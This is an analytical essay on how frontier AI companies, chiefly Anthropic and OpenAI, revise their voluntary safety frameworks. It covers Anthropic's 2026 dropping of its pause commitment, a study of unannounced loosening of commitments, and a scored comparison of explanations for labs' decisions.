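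The same rule had worked well for Claude Opus 4 because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready and Anthropic could apply them without delaying the launch. The pressure became severe only when every cautious option required too large a sacrifice from the company.

Karnofsky writes that he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He advised the Responsible Scaling Officer and could see how the company made these judgments, but he also had a stake in defending them. Even if he is right, pressure could still have distorted the judgments, because when the evidence allows several reasonable conclusions, pressure can push staff toward the most convenient one every time.

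This is the best evidence for the organizational lens. The penalty for a bad finding would have affected anyone who held these jobs, whatever their character. The penalty had also begun to affect planning. Karnofsky says that preparations for the higher safety levels lacked the urgency of the work on ASL-3 because the goals were so remote. Staff could attempt projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

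Anthropic's firmest promise in version 3.0 was to maintain protections it already had, which also fits the organizational lens. But version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, which fits that lens less well than the four small revisions that followed in less than five months.

Under the new policy, a finding of high risk doesn't automatically stop development, so reporting one does less harm to the company. It would still be bad publicity and could alarm customers, investors and regulators, so the change probably reduces the pressure on staff to understate risk without removing it. The change also means an honest finding has less effect on what the company does.

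### Would it have happened without Karnofsky?

Karnofsky takes "significant responsibility" for the change. He began pushing for it a month after he joined Anthropic full-time and led the work on the new text. The change also fits his views, since he says he never expected safety policies to produce a voluntary pause. He adds that he would have proposed a far less ambitious design in 2023 if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

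Some of Karnofsky's colleagues seem to have seen the policy differently. One critic who replied to his post recalled Anthropic employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast. Someone with that view in Karnofsky's job would probably have tried to keep the commitment to pause, for example by asking for an outside body to decide when it applied.

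But Karnofsky needed the support of the chief executive and the board to change the policy, and the change took about a year, so he evidently had to persuade people. Some of them then defended the change in public. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

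Anthropic's leaders also expected its models to reach the higher thresholds soon. Even without Karnofsky, they would have had to choose within a couple of years between pausing, using the escape clause and rewriting the policy. Several of them thought pausing alone made little sense, so they would probably have avoided it.

The personal lens explains the timing and design of version 3.0 better than it explains the decision to drop the pause commitment. Another person might have waited until a model crossed a threshold and then used the escape clause in a hurry, but Karnofsky wanted to act earlier. The Roadmap also reflects his view that a goal motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable.

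### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and since 2024 the escape clause had made its requirements conditional. Karnofsky concedes that people could still easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had understood it that way. In the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, she describes the policy as a pledge to stop building models the company couldn't control.

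The critic who replied to Karnofsky said that Anthropic employees had told him to hold the company to its thresholds, and that some had said it was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. He had warned them that such protection was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it applied. By his account, they dismissed this and told him to defer to the company's security experts.

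The critic cited an old exchange with Anthropic's Evan Hubinger as evidence. Hubinger replied that he had only been explaining when the policy required a pause, which the text made clear, and had not claimed that the text would never change. He added that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation. The critic thought this missed the point, because a company that can cancel a commitment whenever it becomes burdensome hasn't really committed itself.

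Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy, but that doesn't fully answer this complaint. In 2023, the company wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting the tests, so a reader could accept that the details would change and still expect the commitment to pause to remain. However, the private conversations are known mainly from the critic's account, and assurances from a few employees don't establish what the company's leaders intended.

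Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, thinks the old policy offered little protection. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says Anthropic had focused on future catastrophes and neglected the harm its models could already do. She describes the change as dropping a "veneer of safety".

Other critics pointed to financial interests. Amodei and many others at Anthropic owned shares in the company, and Karnofsky is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public on November 19, 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, a pause that reduced the share price by 1 percent would have cost shareholders $15 billion.

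This is a good reason to give less weight to insiders' assurances about things outsiders can't check, including the claim that nobody made unreasonable calls. It doesn't refute the arguments for version 3.0, which outsiders can judge for themselves. It also reveals little about Karnofsky in particular, because almost any senior employee in his place would have had a financial interest in avoiding a pause.

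The day before the shares went on sale, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the organizers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally.

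The word "quietly" doesn't describe version 3.0 well, since Anthropic announced it and Karnofsky explained it at length, but it fits the 2024 footnote better. The signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. People with such different views could agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved and still disagree about whether it should have kept its commitment to pause. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic that Hendrycks has advised.

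### Why two GovAI researchers became more positive

Williams and Freund were also rather negative about version 3.0 at first. They worried that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic had broken that commitment, it would have faced public scrutiny and perhaps government action, and an actual pause would have shown that it took the danger seriously. They doubted that admitting to a high risk in a Risk Report would have the same effect.

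They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. The company had not weakened any existing safeguard. They also valued the Risk Reports, because no other frontier lab gave such a structured explanation of why it was going ahead with its models, including those only its staff could use.

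They still criticized Anthropic for setting its own goals, grading its own progress and usually deciding what to remove from its reports. They said it could have promised a minimum number of staff for the goals in its Roadmap, or required the board to approve the release of very capable models. They also argued that if Anthropic believes no company can safely slow down alone, it should campaign harder for regulation. Finally, they warned that other labs might copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports.

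Williams and Freund disagree with the harsher critics partly about how likely Anthropic was to keep its promise to pause. If it would never have paused, the public lost little protection in February 2026 and gained some information. If there was even a 10 percent chance that it would have paused when a model became truly dangerous, losing that chance could outweigh the benefit of many Risk Reports. Karnofsky predicts that no frontier lab will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. His prediction supports the more positive view of the rewrite, but it also implies that the old policy protected the public less than many people believed.

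## How labs revise their safety frameworks

Anthropic was unusually open about its rewrite. Labs have revised their frameworks many times, and most of the changes attracted little attention. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counted these changes to find out how often companies loosen their commitments and whether a company's own account of a revision reveals the change.

### What Zhu counted

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected nearly every public version of 12 companies' safety frameworks. Zhu then took 12 pairs of consecutive versions from the seven companies that had published more than one, and traced each commitment from the older text to the newer one. A commitment was any statement of what the company would do, from a firm "must" to a loose "may". The pairs contained 710 commitments, 173 of which appeared only in the newer version.

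A change was material, rather than just a rewording, if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what had to happen after a given test result.

Zhu then asked whether someone who had read only the company's account of the revision, such as a change log or a blog post, would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta, for example, announced in its log that its response to a "High" model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." Microsoft only partly announced that it would discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six, because it mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" in its log without giving the direction. Zhu counted a change as silent if the company didn't mention that type of commitment in its account. In its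 2026 rewrite, for instance, Anthropic silently dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version doesn't. Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account, and they contained 392 material changes:

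strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / material changes = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64 percent

lenient rate = silent / material changes = 118 / 392 = 30 percent

Both rates depend on the unit counted. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the rates fell to 49 and 20 percent.

How a company reports its revisions may also matter. Only Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit. It did so for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. In an explanation of that version thousands of words long, Anthropic fully announced only 28 of the 86 material changes. The 28 included the end of its commitment to pause.

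The coding has weaknesses. Zhu was the only human coder, wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the repeat coding, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The models largely agreed with Zhu on which commitments had changed and in which direction, but agreed less on whether a company had announced a change. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two models that had not taken part before scored about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Rechecking the disputed cases cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent but moved the strict rate only from 67 to 64 percent. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether 64 percent is high for documents of this kind.

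### Most changes loosen a commitment

Companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75 percent) of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially. A relocated commitment remained only in another document or in a list of recommendations.

| Company | Pairs of versions | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
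| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account |

The 75 percent figure excludes the 173 additions. If every addition counts as a strengthening, only about 48 percent of all material changes loosened the frameworks. Neither figure measures the net effect on safety, because dropping a promise to pause counts the same as holding a meeting less often. Zhu also classed 54 commitments that had moved in both directions as weakened, and excluding them lowers the 75 percent to 70. Leaving out each company in turn gives between 67 and 78 percent, so the result doesn't depend on any one company.

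Companies were also less open about loosening a commitment than about tightening one. By the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52 percent of strengthenings (28 of 54). If the changes were independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance, but changes in the same revision usually aren't independent.

Much of the gap comes from Google DeepMind, which fully announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. For example, it changed one threshold from AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" to acceleration "from historical rates", with no number, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Without Google DeepMind's two revisions, Zhu's counts give 65 percent against 59. By the lenient measure, the gap for all companies nearly disappears, at 33 percent against 30. Companies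 therefore mentioned the general subject of a change about equally often for weakenings and strengthenings, but were vaguer about weakenings.

### Structural secrecy and decoupling

Zhu compares two explanations from the sociology of organizations. One is structural secrecy, a term Diane Vaughan used in her study of the Challenger launch for situations where specialists each know their own part of the work and nobody sees the whole. At a lab, the biology team might edit a threshold, the security team might edit an access rule, and the lawyers might change a few verbs. Whoever writes the change log knows the main themes of the revision but not every edit. This would explain why companies announced a third of the changes only partly. It would also allow a framework to become much weaker without anyone at the company having assessed the combined effect of the edits.

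The other explanation is decoupling, which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977. They argued that organizations adopt formal rules partly to look legitimate, and keep those rules separate from their daily work. An organization that does this has a reason to publicize the rules it adds and say less about the ones it relaxes.

Structural secrecy does not explain why silence would depend on a change's direction, because whoever writes a change log can overlook a tightened rule as easily as a loosened one. Decoupling does explain this, so it fits the difference between 70 and 52 percent better. It fits only loosely, though, because companies have most reason to show off new commitments, yet 62 percent of the additions were silent too. Zhu also compared public frameworks with public accounts of their revision, and did not observe what the companies did. The study can therefore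 detect selective display, but not the gap between display and practice that gives decoupling its name.

Zhu does not infer intent. The people who write a change log may have spent months on a new kind of report and be eager to describe it, while no one has a similar reason to mention a deleted sentence. That would produce the same pattern even if nobody wanted to hide anything.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

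OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was the company's first safety framework. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it on April 15, 2025. These are some of the changes:

| Subject | 2023 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | A "High" model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
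| Less careful rivals | No exception | OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" |
| Outside access | OpenAI will "continue to enable external research and government access" | OpenAI works with outside testers if it thinks a release warrants it and they are available |
| Fine-tuned versions of a model below "High" | No general exemption | "Will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" |
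| Emergency drills | At least once a year | No requirement |

The two release rules may not differ much in practice, because the old one also let OpenAI release a high-risk model once safeguards had reduced the risk to "medium".

The exception for less careful rivals was new. It applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

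This last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still allows weak safeguards when a rival's are weaker. If, for example, OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rated 2, the condition would let OpenAI drop to 3. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met.

Other labs' frameworks have used similar wording. Stelling and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind revised its framework in 2025 to let the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario. If several labs measure themselves against one another, a lab that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has defended relative standards by arguing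 that fixed ones could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

OpenAI disclosed its exception in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version, which said "we may adjust our requirements" and listed the conditions. The change log was less clear. It didn't mention that requirements might fall, and it used the phrase "clarify our focus on marginal risk" although the 2023 version had no such clause. Zhu counts the announcement as part of the company's account and so classes the change as announced. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Critics also objected that OpenAI, having moved persuasion risks out of the framework, no longer required tests of whether its models could spread disinformation.

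OpenAI didn't mention the weaker promise of outside access or the exemption for fine-tuned models in its account. Zhu found that the company fully announced 18 of the 42 material changes, partly announced 14 and didn't announce the other 10. OpenAI strengthened two existing commitments and weakened or removed 30. Since May 2026, outsiders have also had to keep track of a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under Californian and European law.

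The company gave technical reasons for the revision. Its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards, but it expected this to change soon, so it needed to plan safeguards in more detail. It had also found a mistake in the 2023 version, which measured the effect of safeguards by rerunning the same capability tests on the protected model. The company called this a "flawed approach" in the new version. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may do badly on such a test even if a determined attacker could still get around the refusals.

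These reasons explain the new rules for testing safeguards better than they explain the exception for rivals. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still stated the old release rule. It added the exception two months later, but neither the new framework nor the announcement cites a rival's model that made it necessary. OpenAI may have wanted to settle the question before it arose, which is sensible planning. Viewed through the organizational lens, the company also loosened its requirements just as they were about to become expensive to meet.

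### Two studies that score the companies

Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria to compare 12 companies' frameworks with risk management in older high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. Low scores are unsurprising, because the older industries have had decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best existing provision for each criterion from among the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent, so most companies could promise more than they do.

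The scores cover only the written frameworks, so they provide little evidence of how companies behave. xAI, for example, shared the top score for promising to inform the public about risks, although it had released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores are more useful for measuring how far a framework constrains a company. If a company promises only that it "may consider" a pause, it keeps its promise whether it pauses or not. The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework, which it replaced in February 2026.

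Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to studying conduct. In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the US government, covering areas such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent.

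The average score was lowest for the security of model weights. The paper's summary gives an average of 17 percent and lists Palantir among the companies with zero, but the detailed results show Palantir with full marks, which raises the average to 23 percent. Either way, most of the 16 companies had published nothing on the subject that satisfied the researchers.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores are also uninformative. The average score for labeling AI-generated audio and images was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks.

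The scores also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues did not measure the companies' practices before 2023. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 45 percent. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, those companies could have scored higher without changing what they did.

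### Do labs loosen commitments because they learn?

If the technical lens is right, frameworks won't necessarily keep getting stricter. An if-then commitment already requires more safeguards as models become more capable, so protection can grow while the text stays the same. Labs wrote the first frameworks before anyone had used one, so some revisions must be corrections.

However, experience should also reveal rules that were too lax. If first drafts were equally likely to err in either direction, about half the changes to existing commitments would have strengthened them, but only a quarter did. Learning can explain this only if the first drafts were mostly too strict. That is plausible, because the people who wrote them could not yet know how burdensome the safeguards would be, and Karnofsky has said as much about Anthropic's policy. Linstone's rule would also lead one to expect overly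 strict first drafts, because technical staff write the commitments and other parts of the company discover the burden when they have to carry them out.

Some evidence suggests that labs revise their frameworks because they have learned from experience. OpenAI replaced a poor way of testing safeguards with a better one. In their April 2026 revisions, Meta and Google DeepMind each strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened, and Meta added 57 new ones. A lab that was only trying to escape its obligations would have had little reason to make these changes.

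Learning is a less convincing explanation when a lab removes a numerical threshold without setting a new one. If Google DeepMind had found that a doubling of the pace of AI progress was the wrong threshold, one would expect it to choose a better number. In June 2026, xAI similarly replaced a limit on how often a model could lie in a particular test with general language about acceptable risk. Both companies may have concluded that the numbers measured the wrong thing, but they would then have good reason to explain the change, since outsiders are likely to suspect them of weakening their commitments.

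The personal lens explains little about the overall direction of the revisions. In nine of the 12 pairs, most of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, and these pairs came from six companies with very different leaders. The organizational lens explains the direction of the revisions better than their size. It predicts small edits, but more than half of the roughly 540 commitments in the older versions changed materially. Zhu's selection exaggerates the amount of change because it leaves out the revisions for which Anthropic published marked-up copies. Zhu traced one of these separately and found only five material changes, four of which weakened commitments.

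The timing of a revision could help to distinguish the explanations, but a late change can fit both, as Anthropic's amendment of May 2025 did. Stelling and colleagues describe a similar case at xAI. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer included them. xAI may have decided that the thresholds were too low to indicate real danger, or it may have removed them because Grok 4 had already exceeded them. The company did not publish an explanation for the revision, so outsiders can't tell which.

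## Which lens predicts best

When a company weakens a commitment without explaining why, as xAI did in August 2025, that case alone can't show which lens is right. Comparing the lenses' forecasts across several decisions can show more, so the table covers eleven decisions by four companies. A tick means the forecast came true, ½ means it partly came true, and a cross means it failed. A dash means the lens supported no definite forecast. The naive forecast is that nothing changes, or that the company does what it has announced.

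| Decision | Technical | Organizational | Personal | Naive | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023 | Altman stays, since no test has found a danger ✗ | He stays, since no procedure calls for a change ✗ | He goes once four directors distrust him ✓ | He stays ✗ | Four directors removed him |
| The next five days | Microsoft backs him to protect its investment ½ | He returns, since OpenAI depends on its staff and investor ✓ | He stays out while those directors have the votes ✗ | He stays out ✗ | He returned |
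| Superalignment team, 2023–24 | It grows as models become more capable ✗ | It gets less than OpenAI promised but survives ½ | It loses resources after Sutskever breaks with Altman ½ | It keeps its share ✗ | It got far less than promised, then closed |
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | On time unless tests are alarming ✓ | On time, with testing fitted in ✓ | – | On time ✓ | On time, after a week of tests |
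| Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, March 2025 | At launch, with the test results ✗ | – | – | At launch, as promised ✗ | 22 days after launch |
| Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | No change without new evidence ✗ | Narrowed to what teams can deliver by launch ✓ | – | No change ✗ | Narrowed eight days before launch |
| Claude Opus 4 safeguards, May 2025 | Stronger than Sonnet 4's ✓ | What the rule for unclear results requires ✓ | – | Same as the last model's ✗ | Stronger than Sonnet 4's |
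| Grok 4 system card, July 2025 | At launch, given the model's new abilities ✗ | None, as before ✓ | – | None, as before ✓ | None at launch |
| Anthropic's military terms, February 2026 | A compromise that protects revenue ✗ | Existing terms stay ✓ | Amodei refuses to change them ✓ | Existing terms stay ✓ | Anthropic refused to change them |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause, February 2026 | Stays until new evidence or a reckless rival appears ✗ | Small edits loosen it ½ | Karnofsky gets it replaced ✓ | Stays ✗ | A complete rewrite dropped it |
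| GPT-6 Astra safeguards, September 2026 | Tightest where tests found most danger ✓ | What the framework requires at "Critical" ✓ | – | Same as the last model's ✗ | Limits on its strongest hacking abilities |
| **Score** | **3½ of 11** | **8 of 10** | **3½ of 5** | **3 of 11** | |

The organizational lens has the best score. It often predicts that nothing will change, but that only partly explains its score, because it also scored 5 points in the eight cases where the naive forecast failed, supporting a forecast in seven of them. But someone who already knew the outcomes reconstructed all these forecasts, so the scores are probably too high for all three lenses.

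### Scores open to dispute

The personal lens gets full marks for Altman's dismissal only if the forecaster knew what four directors privately thought of him. Similarly, forecasting Anthropic's rewrite required knowing that Karnofsky was leading it. An outsider who knew neither would have had no forecast in either case, and the personal lens would score 1½ of 3.

The technical lens might deserve more credit for the rewrite. Its competitive variant, strategic calculation, implied that Anthropic would avoid pausing alone. The lens gets a cross because it was wrong about the timing, since Anthropic acted before the situation it feared had arisen. Even with a tick there, the technical lens would score only 4½ out of 11.

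For the Gemini model card, the organizational lens has a dash because Google published its reporting schedule only after the launch. Anyone who knew the schedule could have predicted the delay. The GPT-4o launch doesn't show which lens predicts best, because the tests found nothing alarming enough to change the plan.

The decision on Astra that earned the technical lens a tick also has a rival explanation. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. It was then preparing to go public and had to reassure both investors and governments. A cautious release could have reassured them whatever the tests found, although the tests do explain why the limits applied to hacking.

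### A division of labor between the lenses

The cases suggest that each lens might best predict a different kind of decision. If so, evidence about risk would best predict which safeguards a lab builds, organizational factors would best predict timing and the direction of policy changes, and facts about individuals would best predict breaks with routine.

The hypothesis doesn't cover staffing, so it doesn't apply to the Superalignment team, and it gives no forecast for the Gemini card. In the other nine cases, using the lens it recommends scores 7½ points, the same as using the organizational lens every time. The two approaches differ only on Altman's dismissal, which the personal lens predicted, and his return, which the organizational lens predicted. The table therefore gives no reason to prefer the hypothesis to the organizational lens alone.

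The part about safeguards has some further support. In the Opus 4 and Astra cases, the organizational forecast was that the lab would follow its own rule, but the rule required different safeguards depending on the test results, so someone who knew only the rule couldn't have said which model would get stronger protection. Concern about misuse also led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2 and Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5, although no threshold required either precaution.

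Other safeguards fit the technical lens badly. None of the tests OpenAI required before its April 2025 update measured sycophancy, so the launch procedure determined what evidence existed. Anthropic changed Fable 5's hidden limits in response to complaints.

Most of the policy revisions that Zhu studied weakened more existing commitments than they strengthened, as the organizational lens would predict. Meta's and Google DeepMind's revisions of April 2026 strengthened more than they weakened. xAI's move to publishing model cards on time fits neither the organizational nor the personal lens well.

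The claim about individuals doesn't clearly define a break with routine. Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's demand broke with the government but kept the company's own terms, so an analyst could call it either a break with routine or a continuation of it. Altman's return suggests that individuals start breaks with routine but the organization determines whether they last. This amended claim also fits the rewrite, since Karnofsky's proposal relieved many of his colleagues of requirements they couldn't meet. But it comes from the same cases it explains, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

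A simpler rule is that labs adopt safety measures that require little sacrifice and drop those that require a lot. It correctly predicts what happened to the Superalignment team, the security standard and the commitment to pause. It fails for the Gemini and Grok model cards, which would have taken little effort to publish on time, and for Anthropic's refusal, which put billions of dollars of revenue at risk. The size of the sacrifice is therefore a useful guide to whether a commitment will last, but it fails to predict some of the decisions that outsiders most wanted to predict.

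### Forecasts made in advance

Several people published forecasts about safety frameworks before anyone knew the outcome. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) promoted the frameworks as a first step that labs could take on their own, but predicted that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped refine the idea, wrote that policies like Anthropic's would create urgency around protective measures and make a pause more likely if those measures weren't ready. Karnofsky's account of the work on jailbreaks, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suggests that Christiano was right about the urgency. The second benefit didn't appear. When Anthropic's leaders expected the required safeguards to be out of reach, they changed the policy.

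Evan Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's original policy, was more optimistic. *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) described a path in which labs would promise to stop scaling at certain capabilities until they met safety targets, and governments would then turn these promises into law. He thought labs would accept strict conditions on future models because they are more willing to give up potential future value than value they already have. For the same reason, such a promise might not last, because by the time the condition applies, the lab would have to give up value it already has.

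Hubinger was partly right about regulation. Karnofsky says that a requirement to have such a policy is a large part of the most promising laws that have passed or nearly passed. But he doesn't think governments have come close to requiring pauses or specific, ambitious safeguards.

A commenter on Hubinger's post warned that "when it really counts" labs would decide that their policies didn't require a pause and press ahead. The commenter expected regulators to support the labs because they were already doing everything practical, and wanted labs to write separate policies for what they would do alone and what they would do under an international agreement. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The warning was right about the result, but Anthropic reached it by openly replacing its commitment, not merely reinterpreting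 it.

Another critic, Siméon Campos (2023), suggested in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* renaming these policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and stating at the start of each that it was voluntary. This would have more accurately described how Anthropic later treated its policy.

The most specific forecast that came true was about security. Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, thought no company was likely to protect its models against the most capable states if it had to do so within four years, particularly without a "crippling tax on productivity". A year later, Karnofsky gave much the same reason for the rewrite.

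Traders on Manifold, a prediction market site that uses play money, also thought a pause was unlikely. They bet on whether the security promises in Anthropic's 2023 policy would lead the company to stop scaling for a month or longer. The market attracted few traders. Their bets had once implied a 35 percent chance of a pause, but implied 21 percent in February 2025 and 11 percent that October. One trader objected that a brief pause with only token safety improvements would count, and put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5 percent. The market's creator also said that replacing the commitments with ones that weren't strictly stronger would count as "No", since the old ones would then not have mattered.

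In May 2025, Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* gave a 12 percent chance that any of the three would announce, before 2026, that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. Even a very short pause would have counted, but no lab announced one. This outcome is weak evidence about whether 12 percent was a good estimate. Someone who had said 2 percent would have given the actual outcome a probability of 98 percent, against the market's 88, so the likelihood ratio is only 0.98 / 0.88 = 1.11.

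Karnofsky predicted in February 2026 that no frontier lab would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, since some rivals would exploit a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to contradicting this prediction that summer, when they took steps to pause training during security investigations. But no published account attributes these steps to a threshold in either company's framework.

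Karnofsky's forecast is hard to prove wrong because it has no deadline and doesn't define "significantly". He also helped remove the commitment that could have made it fail. Still, he and the early critics have so far been right about pauses, and the defenders were right that the policies could speed up work on safeguards.

Most of the successful forecasters reasoned about competition and cost, but none of them predicted who would lead the change or in which month it would happen. Strategic calculation may therefore be better at predicting whether a lab will keep an expensive promise than when the lab will drop it. The scoring table gives little credit for predicting whether a lab will keep its promise.

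### What the case record leaves out

Eleven decisions are a small sample, and many of them are connected. Altman's dismissal, his return and the decline of the Superalignment team all involved the same conflict at OpenAI. Anthropic set the Opus 4 safeguards and narrowed its security standard for the same launch. It also refused the Defense Department's terms and rewrote its policy in the same week, under the same leaders.

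These cases group into seven separate episodes, and the organizational lens supported forecasts in six of them. Averaging its scores within each episode gives 5¼ of 6. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 5 of 6 right about 11 percent of the time and at least 8 of 10 right about 5 percent of the time, so the organizational lens's lead is less impressive than it first appears.

The sample also favors scandals and surprises, because journalists write about a week of rushed tests more often than about a launch that followed a lab's procedures without trouble. If we added 20 uneventful releases for which every forecast was right, the naive forecast's score would rise from 27 to 74 percent, and the technical lens's from 32 to 76 percent. The organizational lens would still lead with 93 percent, but the naive forecast would also do fairly well.

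A lab that postpones an unannounced model after a bad test doesn't have to explain a missed date, so the public record may understate how often test results affect timing. Governments may also be involved without outsiders knowing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) occasionally slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Someone who saw only the release date could mistake the agency's influence for caution or a change in the company's schedule.

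OpenAI accounts for five of the eleven decisions and Anthropic for four. Sworn testimony, resignation statements, old policies and Karnofsky's long account make these two companies unusually easy to study. Google DeepMind and xAI have one case each, and Meta and the Chinese labs have none. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, so a pattern that holds at these two may not hold at a large company funded by advertising or at a lab under a different government.

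Many of the witnesses also stood to gain from the explanation they gave. Executives benefit if a decision seems to result from careful analysis, and people who lost an internal dispute may blame whoever defeated them. Karnofsky's description of pressure on staff is more credible because it reflects poorly on his employer, but it also supports the policy change he wanted. Documents written before a decision are better evidence than any of these accounts, but few labs publish them.

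### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The findings didn't affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, and posed no immediate threat to the public.

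The companies had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause, and it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

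The NSA had reportedly asked for a pause, but VandeHei wrote on December 6 that it was unclear whether all the labs had agreed. The next day, The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cited two anonymous sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused such research at the agency's request. They said Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

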